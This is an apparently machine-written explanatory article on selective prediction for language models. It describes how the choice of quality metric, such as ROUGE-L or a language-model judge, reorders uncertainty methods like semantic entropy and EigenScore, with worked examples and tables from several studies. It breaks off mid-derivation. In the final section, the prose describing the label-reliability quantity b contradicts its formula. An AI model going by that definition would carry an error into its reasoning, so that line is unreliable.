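# How the choice of quality metric changes the results of selective prediction studies

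## What is selective prediction, and what part does the quality metric play?

Selective prediction means using a model's answer only when the answer's uncertainty score is low enough. When the score is too high, the system abstains or passes the case to a person or another model. Researchers first developed the idea for classifiers that could reject an input, and later applied it to language models, which can produce fluent answers that are wrong. It matters most where a wrong answer does far more harm than a missing one. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) give the example of a healthcare system that withholds its most uncertain outputs and leaves those cases to a human operator.

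Some developers train a model to abstain by itself. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) examines a simpler arrangement, in which the model is unchanged and the system compares a score with a threshold after each answer to decide whether to abstain. Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark alone contains nearly thirty procedures for computing such a score. Testing which of them work requires a set of answers whose quality is already known. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, most studies use an automatic procedure, the quality metric, to decide which answers were good. The ranking of the scoring methods therefore depends partly on the quality metric, which the study did not set out to test.

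### The evaluation pipeline

A comparison of uncertainty methods has four steps. First, a model answers a set of questions. Second, each uncertainty method gives every answer a score, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be bad. Third, a quality metric labels each answer's correctness, usually by comparing it with a reference answer from the dataset. Finally, a performance measure combines the scores and labels into one number per method, which is used to rank the methods. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *MCQA-Eval* that flaws in the labelling step carry through to the final number, which is especially a problem when the methods perform similarly.

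In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) carried out these steps at a realistic scale. They had four small open models answer 300 factual questions by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). For the uncertainty methods that need several answers, they drew ten more per question with random sampling. They computed uncertainty scores with seven methods, labelled the greedy answers both by hand and with a range of automatic metrics, and ranked the methods once for each set of labels. The answers and scores stayed fixed, so any change in the ranking came from the labels.

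Researchers use the quality metric only during the study. A deployed system has no reference answers to compare its outputs with, so it relies on the uncertainty score and the threshold alone. If a faulty metric led the developers to choose the wrong method, they cannot detect the mistake from the running system.

### Uncertainty methods

White-box uncertainty methods use the model's token probabilities or internal activations, while black-box methods use only the generated text. Black-box methods therefore also work with models offered through an online service.

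*Sequence probability* is the simplest white-box score. The model assigns each token of its answer y a probability, given the question x and the tokens already written, and the method multiplies them over the L tokens of the answer:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

The uncertainty score is −P or 1 − P, which rank answers in the same order. Researchers call it negative sequence probability or, somewhat confusingly, maximum sequence probability (MSP). Each token probability is at most 1, so their product P shrinks as the answer gets longer. Three tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten such tokens give 0.35, although the model's confidence at each step is the same.

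*Perplexity* averages over the tokens instead:

exp( −(1/L) × Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is 1.11 in both of these cases. *Mean token entropy* also averages over tokens, but it measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary at each step.

These scores treat a change of wording as if it were a change of mind. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed *semantic entropy* to get round this. They sample several answers to the same question and group the ones that mean the same. Two answers go into one group if each entails the other according to a natural language inference model, a smaller network trained to classify whether one text follows from another. The probabilities within a group are added up, and the score is the entropy over groups c:

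SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

In Kuhn and colleagues' worked example, a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Counted as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two versions of Paris as one answer lowers the entropy to 0.33. The grouping is sometimes wrong. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand, the inference model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. *Naive entropy* is calculated without grouping the answers.

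Other sampling methods need no probabilities. *Lexical similarity* is the average word overlap between pairs of sampled answers, and low overlap counts as uncertainty. The *degree matrix* method fills a table with pairwise similarities, often from an inference model, and takes the average distance between answers. Benchmarks also often include two refinements of the probability scores. *Claim-conditioned probability* (CCP) swaps each token for its likely alternatives and computes how much of the probability goes to alternatives that preserve the meaning. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (SAR) gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning and to sampled answers that resemble the others.

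One can also put the question to the model. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced *P(True)* in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt shows it that answer and asks whether it is true, and the method reads off the probability of the token "True":

U = 1 − P("True" | question, proposed answer)

*Verbalised confidence* is the confidence that the model states in its reply. The prompt asks for both an answer and a confidence, so the model might write "9.8, 80%" instead of just "9.8", an example from *SteerConf* (2025). In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues tested several versions, some with numbers and some with phrases of likelihood that the researcher converts into numbers. P(True) and verbalised confidence are easy to confuse because both involve asking the model. *Large Language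 Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) explains that P(True) comes from the probabilities behind the output, whereas a verbalised percentage comes from the text itself.

*EigenScore*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, goes below the text to the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. For each of K sampled answers the method takes the vector of the last token at a middle layer. It then computes the K × K covariance matrix Σ of these vectors and the score

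E = (1/K) × log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) × Σ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix after the small constant α has gone onto its diagonal. When the sampled answers agree in meaning, their vectors nearly coincide and almost all the eigenvalues sit close to α. Chen and colleagues used ten answers and α = 0.001, so each such eigenvalue contributes a logarithm of about −6.9 and pulls the score down. Answers with different meanings spread the vectors out and raise it.

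A *trained probe* also reads hidden states, but it learns from examples. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) uses a logistic regression that takes the hidden state of the final answer token and predicts whether the answer is correct. A related method from Kadavath and colleagues, P(IK), for "I know", estimates whether the model can answer a question before it has proposed an answer. Probes need labelled training answers, and those labels usually come from a quality metric, so the metric is used both to train the probe and to evaluate it.

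### Quality metrics

*Overlap metrics* count the words that an answer shares with the reference. The strictest is exact match. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts shared runs of words and penalises outputs that are too short. Token F1, also known as SQuAD F1 after the question-answering dataset, ignores word order. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. Most studies of uncertainty use the F1 version:

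F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Word overlap takes little compute and has a long history in question answering, but it measures shared words rather than meaning. Vashurin and colleagues mention an answer that differs from the reference only by a "not", which scores high even though it asserts the opposite.

*Embedding similarity* compares texts by how close their vectors are rather than by the words they share. BERTScore gives each token a vector, matches it with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. SentenceBERT turns each text into a single vector and measures the cosine of the angle between the two. Chen and colleagues labelled their answers twice, first counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L exceeded 0.5 and then if its SentenceBERT cosine exceeded 0.9, and reported results for both. Embedding similarity can count near-synonyms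 as matches, but two names or dates of the same kind may also have similar vectors.

*Learned metrics* are models trained on human ratings of text. BLEURT predicts the general quality of an output by comparing it with a reference. COMET does the same for translations, but also uses the source sentence. Both give graded scores, which suit translation because outputs are rarely entirely right or wrong.

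An *entailment judge* checks whether one text supports another. The usual choice is AlignScore, a mid-sized RoBERTa network trained on data from seven language tasks, including inference, fact verification, paraphrase and summarisation. Its score depends on which text is used as the source and which as the claim. For question answering, Vashurin and colleagues use the model's answer as the source and the reference as the claim, so that a correct answer with an added explanation still supports the reference and scores well.

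A *language-model judge* is a general model that takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and outputs whether the answer is correct. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) instructs the judge to decide only whether the answer matches the reference, not to give its own opinion. An answer can therefore be marked correct even if it paraphrases the reference or adds some extra words. The study also used different judges for the training and test labels to keep the two independent.

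Some tasks allow an exact check instead of comparison with a reference text. The main example is *unit tests*, in which researchers run a program the model has written and count it as correct only if it returns the expected result on every test case. Answers to multiple-choice questions can also be checked exactly, by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one.

Ilia and Aziz counted which of these procedures researchers used in 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation, published between 2020 and 2026 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Language-model judges were the most common choice but not a settled standard. They appeared in 26 papers, while 19 used an overlap metric, 14 exact or fuzzy matching and 11 semantic similarity, and some used more than one. Only six papers relied on human labels. Of the 61 that automated the decision, only 14 checked the automatic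 labels against human ones.

### Performance measures

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers at a given threshold, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system gives C right and E wrong answers to N questions, then

coverage = (C + E) / N and selective risk = E / (C + E)

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and undefined risk. Selective risk requires right-or-wrong labels, but coverage can be calculated without them. Both numbers describe only one threshold.

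Most comparisons want a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The commonest is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which about 60% of the papers in Ilia and Aziz's count report. With g for the uncertainty score and h for the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong), Santilli and colleagues write it as

AUROC = P( gᵢ < gⱼ | hᵢ = 1, hⱼ = 0 )

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ordering gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. AUROC requires binary labels because each pair consists of one right and one wrong answer. To use a continuous metric such as ROUGE-L, researchers must first convert its scores to binary labels with a cutoff, which they choose more or less freely.

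The *accuracy–rejection curve* plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share removed, with the least certain answers removed first. The area under it is called AUARC. The curve does not require dividing the answers into pairs or marking each one right or wrong. With a continuous quality score, it plots the average quality of the remaining answers. Some papers plot the same information as a risk–coverage curve, where lower is better.

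The height of a rejection curve depends on how good the model was to begin with. The *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) corrects for this by comparing the method with random rejection and with an oracle that always discards the worst remaining answer:

PRR = (AUC_method − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random)

Here, AUC is the area under the respective rejection curve. A PRR of 1 means that the method did as well as the oracle, 0 means that it did no better than chance, and a negative value means that it did worse than chance. Vashurin and colleagues prefer PRR because it also accepts continuous quality scores, so the study doesn't need a cutoff. PRR still depends on the quality metric, which determines what the oracle discards.

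All these measures evaluate the order of the scores. Calibration measures, such as expected calibration error, test whether stated confidence matches accuracy, for example whether answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that a method which gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, has no calibration error but is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

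### Six answers, labelled twice

In an invented example, a model answers six questions. A human reader finds that answers A, B and C are right and that D, E and F are wrong. Method 1 orders the answers, from most to least sure, as A B C D E F. Method 2 swaps C and D, giving A B D C E F.

Three right and three wrong answers make nine right-wrong pairs. Method 1 ranks the right answer higher in all nine, so its AUROC is 1.00. Method 2 misranks one pair, putting D above C, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, and Method 1 is better by this metric.

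Suppose we now score the answers with ROUGE-L instead of using a human reader. A and B repeat their references word for word, and E and F share no words with theirs. For C, the question is who discovered penicillin, and the reference is "Alexander Fleming". The model wrote "The Scottish bacteriologist Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin at a London hospital in 1928." This is right, but only two of its thirteen words are in the reference, so recall is 1, precision is 0.15 and F1 is 0.27. For D, the question is when the armistice of the First World War took effect. The reference is "11 November 1918", and the model wrote "11 November 1919". Two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.67. With a cutoff of 0.5, C is counted as wrong because it is long, while D is counted as right despite giving the wrong year.

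The nine pairs now match each of A, B and D with each of C, E and F. Method 1's score drops to 0.89 because it ranks C above D, and Method 2's score rises to 1.00, although the model's answers and the two orderings are unchanged.

PRR leads to the same reversal. With human labels, the accuracy of the remaining answers under method 1 is 0.50 with all six kept, 0.60 with five, 0.75 with four, and 1.00 with three or fewer, for an average of 0.81. Method 2 has the same accuracies except with three answers kept, where one of them is D and accuracy is 0.67, so its average is 0.75. Random rejection averages 0.50 and the oracle averages 0.81, so PRR is 1.00 for method 1 and 0.82 for method 2.

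| Source of the labels | Performance measure | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Human reader | PRR | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.5 | AUROC | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.5 | PRR | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L, no cutoff | PRR | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The last row uses the raw ROUGE-L scores. Without the cutoff the gap narrows, but method 2 still wins because D scores 0.67 and C scores 0.27. A different variant of ROUGE-L would have avoided the error. If only answers with full ROUGE-L recall count as right, C passes and D fails, which matches the human reader's judgment.

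Suppose a developer adopts method 2 because of the ROUGE-L result and sets the threshold so that the system answers half the questions. Users will receive A, B and D, and one of these three answers will be wrong, although the selective risk measured with ROUGE-L was zero. With method 1, all three answers would have been right.

This six-answer example was built to produce a reversal, so it can't show how often reversals happen. But Santilli and colleagues varied only the metric and found that published rankings do change in this way.

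The example involves three separate choices: the uncertainty method orders the answers, the quality metric labels each one good or bad, and the performance measure turns the order and the labels into a number. In the table, switching from the human reader to ROUGE-L changes the winner every time, while switching from AUROC to PRR changes only the size of the gap. Performance measures can also produce different rankings, because a rejection curve penalises errors among the most confident answers more heavily than AUROC does. They still use the same labels, so they differ in how they weight the errors, not in which answers they count as wrong.

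In practice, these choices are easy to confuse because the same tools are used for more than one of them. Chen and colleagues used ROUGE-L to compare sampled answers with each other, which is the lexical similarity method, and also as a quality metric, to compare the model's answer with the reference. Natural language inference models group samples for semantic entropy and also label answers as correct. One language model can both supply a P(True) score and act as the judge. Terminology also varies between papers, so readers have to infer from context what "metric" means. Santilli and colleagues call the quality metric a "correctness function", while Liang and colleagues call it a "criterion" and reserve "metric" for AUROC and related measures. Vashurin and colleagues use "metric" for both ROUGE-L and PRR.

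## How much do rankings change in question answering when only the metric changes?

In question answering, replacing an overlap metric with a language-model judge often changes which uncertainty method ranks first. Three research groups measured this effect in 2025, each changing only the labels and keeping the answers and uncertainty scores fixed. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) reports the most detailed scores. In about a quarter of its pairwise comparisons, the method that wins under ROUGE-L loses under the judge.

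Question answering should be an easy case for a quality metric, because the reference answer is usually a name, a date or a short phrase, and people mostly agree on whether an answer matches it.

### Which methods move

Santilli and colleagues compared the most metrics. Four open models of about seven billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answered questions from four datasets. TriviaQA, SimpleQA and NQ-Open, made up of real Google searches, tested what the models remembered. For SQuAD, the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The models had to reply "in a single brief but complete sentence", so most answers were longer than the reference answers.

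The researchers scored the answers with eight uncertainty methods and labelled them with seven quality metrics. ROUGE-L, SQuAD F1 and ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, measure word overlap. BERTScore and SentenceBERT measure embedding similarity. The other two metrics were AlignScore and a prompted judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For each metric, they averaged every method's AUROC over the sixteen combinations of model and dataset.

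The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and the trained probes changed most between the overlap metrics and the judges. Santilli and colleagues suspect that an overlap metric inflated the rank of sequence probability in an earlier benchmark, the first LM-Polygraph paper (2023). They also ranked the answers by length alone, as a baseline. This baseline was competitive with the real methods under most overlap and embedding metrics, because those metrics are also affected by length, but it came last under AlignScore and the prompted judge.

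Rankings were fairly similar under AlignScore, the prompted judge and a strict version of ROUGE-L that requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer. These three metrics also agreed best with human raters, who labelled 450 answers from one of the models. The embedding metrics were designed to capture meaning but had many of the same faults as word overlap.

The scores are averages over sixteen combinations, so a single odd dataset is unlikely to explain the changes. But averages can't show how often a researcher with one model and one dataset would pick a different winner. Janiak and colleagues report scores for each combination separately, so their results can show this.

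### One set of answers, two rankings

Janiak and colleagues tested the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They left out the SQuAD passages, which made that dataset much harder than in Santilli and colleagues' study. They told the models to answer "as briefly as possible". Each model gave one answer to each question at a low temperature, which keeps sampling close to the most probable text, and ten more at a higher temperature for the methods that compare samples.

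The researchers labelled the low-temperature answers twice, once with an overlap metric and once with a judge model. The overlap metric counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L F1 was at least 0.3. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with the reference and classed it as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and they counted refusals as wrong.

Three of the six uncertainty methods were perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore. Length-normalised entropy measures the spread of the sampled answers after averaging each answer's log-probability over its tokens. LogDet takes the log-determinant of the covariance matrix of the hidden states for a single answer. The last method, eRank, uses the eigenvalues λ of such a matrix:

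eRank = exp( −Σ pₖ log pₖ ), where pₖ = λₖ / Σ λⱼ

The measure is high when the hidden states spread evenly over many directions and low when they lie along a few. Janiak and colleagues adapted it as a possible new detector of false answers.

For Mistral's answers to the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, the two sets of labels give these AUROC scores:

| Method | ROUGE-L | Rank | Judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
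| eRank | 0.925 | 1 | 0.678 | 2 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 2 | 0.669 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 3 | 0.584 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 4 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 5 | 0.645 | 4 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 6 | 0.508 | 6 |

When the metric changes from ROUGE-L to the judge, semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity drops from third to fifth. Perplexity leads semantic entropy by 0.016 under ROUGE-L but trails it by 0.145 under the judge.

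About 280 answers (7.8%) are correct under ROUGE-L, compared with about 1,400 (39.0%) under the judge. A high AUROC under ROUGE-L therefore means that a method can separate the few answers that closely resemble their references from the rest, which include most of the answers that the judge accepts.

Janiak and colleagues report falls of "up to 45.9%" in their abstract. That figure is for perplexity, whose score in this table drops from 0.852 with ROUGE-L to 0.584. They divided the difference of 0.268 by the lower score. Dividing by the ROUGE-L score gives a fall of 31%, and EigenScore's reported fall of 30.4% likewise becomes 23%. The paper is inconsistent, since they divide by the ROUGE-L score when comparing different prompts.

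Neither percentage adjusts for the 0.5 AUROC of a random ordering. Perplexity's apparent advantage over chance shrinks by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084. The difference in points, reported with both scores, is therefore easier to interpret than a percentage.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that performance drops across all methods, but eight of the 36 combinations of method, model and dataset score higher under the judge. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, semantic entropy rises from 0.769 to 0.832 and perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. Length-normalised entropy rises on all three datasets for Llama. The ranking changes because some methods lose far more than others.

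### How often the order changes

Six methods form 15 pairs, so the two models and three datasets give 90 comparisons. In 25 of these, the method that ranks higher under ROUGE-L ranks lower under the judge. The table shows how these reversals are distributed. It also includes a second experiment, in which the prompt contained five example questions with short answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The two columns for the best method refer to the prompt without examples.

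| Model and dataset | Best under ROUGE-L | Best under judge | Reversed pairs, no examples | Reversed pairs, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | eRank | Semantic entropy | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Llama, SQuAD | eRank | Semantic entropy | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | eRank | Semantic entropy | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
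| Mistral, SQuAD | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | eRank | Semantic entropy | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Without examples in the prompt, the top-ranked method changes in five of the six cases when the judge replaces ROUGE-L. eRank ranks first in four cases under ROUGE-L and in none under the judge. Researchers who relied on ROUGE-L could have presented eRank as an advance on earlier methods, but Janiak and colleagues report it as a negative result and an example of how the metric can mislead method developers.

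Adding examples to the prompt brings most scores under ROUGE-L and under the judge closer together, because the models imitate the short format of the references. The drop in Llama's average EigenScore result from ROUGE-L to the judge shrinks from 0.077 to 0.015. But for Mistral, the average drop for length-normalised entropy grows from 0.046 to 0.095.

The effect on the ranking is smaller than these averages suggest. With examples, 24 of the 90 comparisons reverse, compared with 25 without them. The number falls from 12 to 6 for Llama but rises from 13 to 18 for Mistral. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, semantic entropy again moves from fourth to first, and perplexity now drops from second to fifth.

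Many of the remaining reversals are between methods that are nearly tied. On Mistral's SQuAD answers, for instance, EigenScore scores 0.691 under the judge and eRank scores 0.690. Janiak and colleagues report single runs, so a lead that small could be due to chance. If we count only reversals in which the winner leads by more than 0.02 under each metric, adding examples to the prompt reduces the number from 15 to 8.

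Janiak and colleagues also measured how well five automatic metrics, used as continuous scores, separate the answers that the judge accepts from those it rejects. Without examples in the prompt, ROUGE did best, with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. BERTScore reached 0.769 and 0.730, and BLEU 0.624 and 0.682. A study that replaced ROUGE with BERTScore would therefore have agreed less with the judge.

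### A human check on disputed answers

These comparisons show that the metrics disagree but not which is right, so Janiak and colleagues asked three people to label 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the results for detecting wrong answers.

| Metric | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
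|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the metric rejected. The paper contradicts itself about ROUGE. The text of its human study twice describes ROUGE's precision as high and adds that ROUGE misses many wrong answers, but the table and the abstract show that ROUGE-L rejects nearly all the wrong answers and many right ones as well.

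The table is the more believable version because its figures are consistent with each other. They match a sample of 70 wrong and 130 right answers, in which ROUGE-L and the judge each reject 67 of the wrong answers. ROUGE-L also rejects 100 of the right answers, and the judge rejects 24. In their error analysis, Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE-L's most common mistake was rejecting right answers because they were long.

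Janiak and colleagues chose the 200 answers to include cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the sample was not random. Their appendix describes all 200 as disagreements, which can't be literally true, because two metrics that each catch 67 of the same 70 wrong answers must agree on at least 64 of them. Still, the extra disagreements make the difference between the metrics look larger than it would on ordinary answers. The study is good evidence that people agree with the judge more often than with ROUGE-L when the two conflict, but it does not show how accurate either metric is overall.

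The judge also wrongly rejected 24 (18%) of the right answers in this sample, so a ranking based on its labels is still affected by labelling errors.

### Choosing the metric to suit the method

If rankings depend on the metric, researchers can make a method look better, intentionally or not, by choosing a metric that favours it. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a method can gain from this choice in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Their question-answering tests used CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD 2.0, with open models from several families.

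They first compared whole rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two metrics put the methods in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. In Janiak and colleagues' scores, the correlation between ROUGE-L and the judge is 0.54 for the Mistral ranking on NQ-Open shown above, and only 0.06 for Mistral on TriviaQA.

On both CoQA and SQuAD, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that rankings differed mainly between judges and overlap metrics. BLEU and ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, were exceptions and agreed with the judges more than the other ROUGE variants did. The researchers traced this to a widely used piece of software that gives a score of zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most references in these datasets have only one or two words, so many answers score zero regardless of their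 content. A metric with such a basic fault can still produce a ranking similar to a judge's, so agreement between two rankings is weak evidence that either is correct.

Santilli and colleagues found that AlignScore's ranking resembled that of their prompted judge, but in Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests AlignScore was always an outlier among the metrics. Ielanskyi and colleagues used the smaller AlignScore model with default settings, and they think adjustments might bring it closer to the other metrics.

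Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of fourteen methods ranked among the top three to measure the gain from choosing a metric. They used an average over several judges as the reference. For each method, they then searched for the metric and settings that improved its position most. The table shows half of the methods.

| Method | Top-three share, average of judges | Top-three share, most favourable metric |
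|---|---|---|
| Lowest token log-probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

G-NLL is the negative log-probability of the greedily decoded answer, so it ranks answers in the same order as sequence probability. With a favourable metric, G-NLL's share rises from 0.375 to 0.688, and perplexity's rises from 0.125 to 0.444. The share rises for thirteen of the fourteen methods and doesn't change for TokenSAR, the part of SAR that weights tokens by their relevance.

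Only three methods can place in the top three of a ranking, so under a single metric the methods' top-three shares can add up to at most three. When each method is scored with the metric that favours it most, the shares add up to 5.25. Several groups could therefore each report a top-three result for their own method, even though those results could not all hold under the same metric. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the largest possible gain and did not examine whether published studies had chosen their metrics in this way. The increases are approximate because some of the shares seem to rest on different numbers of experiments: 0.125 is a whole number of sixteenths, but 0.444 is not.

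In the reference column, answer length reaches the top three more often than perplexity or plain semantic entropy, even though judges provide the labels. Santilli and colleagues' finding that length baselines come last under judges therefore does not always hold.

### How stable is semantic entropy?

Janiak and colleagues report that only semantic entropy's scores stay relatively stable. Its average AUROC changes from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral. When the prompt contains no examples, it ranks first under the judge every time. EigenScore's average AUROC drops by 0.077 for Llama and 0.161 for Mistral.

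Semantic entropy's first-place rank is less stable than its score. Perplexity ranks above it when the prompt contains five examples and the judge grades Llama's answers to NQ-Open and SQuAD. Ielanskyi and colleagues found plain semantic entropy in the top three in only an eighth of cases, although the length-normalised version did better than any other method.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen detection methods in a larger study, *OpenHalDet*. They used the same judge as Janiak and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, and one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B. On this model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.625 over eight question-answering datasets, compared with 0.760 for perplexity, which also scored higher on their other three main models. Their datasets include multiple-choice questions, they drew five samples instead of ten, and they excluded refusals instead of counting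 them as wrong. Any of these choices could contribute to the difference, so a ranking can change even between studies that use the same judge.

The performance measure matters too. Janiak and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, on which semantic entropy does not look stable. For Mistral, its average falls from 0.909 under ROUGE-L to 0.685 under the judge. This drop mostly reflects how many answers are counted as wrong under each metric, because a random ordering's score on this measure equals the share of wrong answers. That share averages 0.86 under ROUGE-L and 0.57 under the judge, so the chance level falls further than semantic entropy's score does.

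### Stronger models

The models in these studies were all open and mostly small. Santilli et al. and Janiak et al. used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Ielanskyi et al. used Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion.

Some studies from 2026 use newer models but vary the metric less. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained its detectors on labels from one judge, GPT-5 mini, and then tested them with labels from another, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every method lost between 0.013 and 0.024 on average, and the best one stayed in first place. These changes are small compared with those between ROUGE-L and a judge, but the experiment did not include an overlap metric.

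*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) and *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) both study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both papers replaced their usual judge with ROUGE-L, BLEURT and a second judge, and both report that their new method performs well under every metric. This check is useful, but it was meant to defend one method, and a method can stay first while the order of the others changes.

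*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared noisy labels with clean ones on questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. Detectors built on language models looked better than they were when a language model had also produced the labels, so the labelling errors favoured one kind of method even though no overlap metric was involved.

Other researchers have switched to language-model judges. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which includes answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, uses a judge and cites Santilli and colleagues as the reason. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested recent judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, against 900 human labels. All the automatic labels agreed with the human labels substantially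 less than two people agreed with each other. The answers came from models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the study did not compare rankings of uncertainty methods.

None of these studies tests how the ranking of a broad set of methods would change on a current frontier model's answers if a judge replaced an overlap metric. The effect could be smaller, because a model that keeps to the requested format writes fewer long answers that ROUGE-L would wrongly reject. It could be larger, because a better model makes fewer real errors, so the metric's mistakes make up a larger share of the answers labeled wrong. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters answered about 96% of the SQuAD questions correctly. At that rate, 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If a metric also rejects 5% of the 960 correct answers, it adds 48 false errors, and more than half of the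 answers it labels wrong are correct.

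## When do labelling errors reorder the methods?

The order of the methods depends more on which answers are mislabelled than on how many are. If a metric's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, they pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so on a single dataset the order can change only by chance. If the errors fall mainly on answers that one method is unsure of, they bias that method's AUROC, and more data won't remove the bias. In the six-answer example, two wrong labels reversed the order because of which answers they affected.

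### Errors that are independent of the score

Let h be the true correctness of an answer and ĥ the label that the metric gives it, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Two numbers describe how reliable the labels are:

a = P(h = 1 | ĥ = 1) and b = P(h = 0 | ĥ = 0)

a is the share of answers labelled "right" that are actually right, and b is the share of answers labelled "wrong" that are actually right. A is the true AUROC of an uncertainty method, and M is the AUROC a study measures with the metric's labels.

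To compute M, the study compares answers labelled right with answers labelled wrong. Because some labels are mistaken, these pairs are a mixture of four kinds:

| True status of the answer labelled right | True status of the answer labelled wrong | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labelled right has the lower uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | ab | A |
| Right | Right | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
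| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that the errors are independent of the uncertainty score given the true label. The metric must reject right answers with low uncertainty scores as often as right answers with high ones, and it must accept wrong answers equally often whatever their score. The error rates for right and wrong answers may differ. The errors can also be the same on every run. ROUGE-L always mislabels the same answers, but its errors could still be independent of a particular method's scores.

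Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

M = abA + 0.5[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − A)

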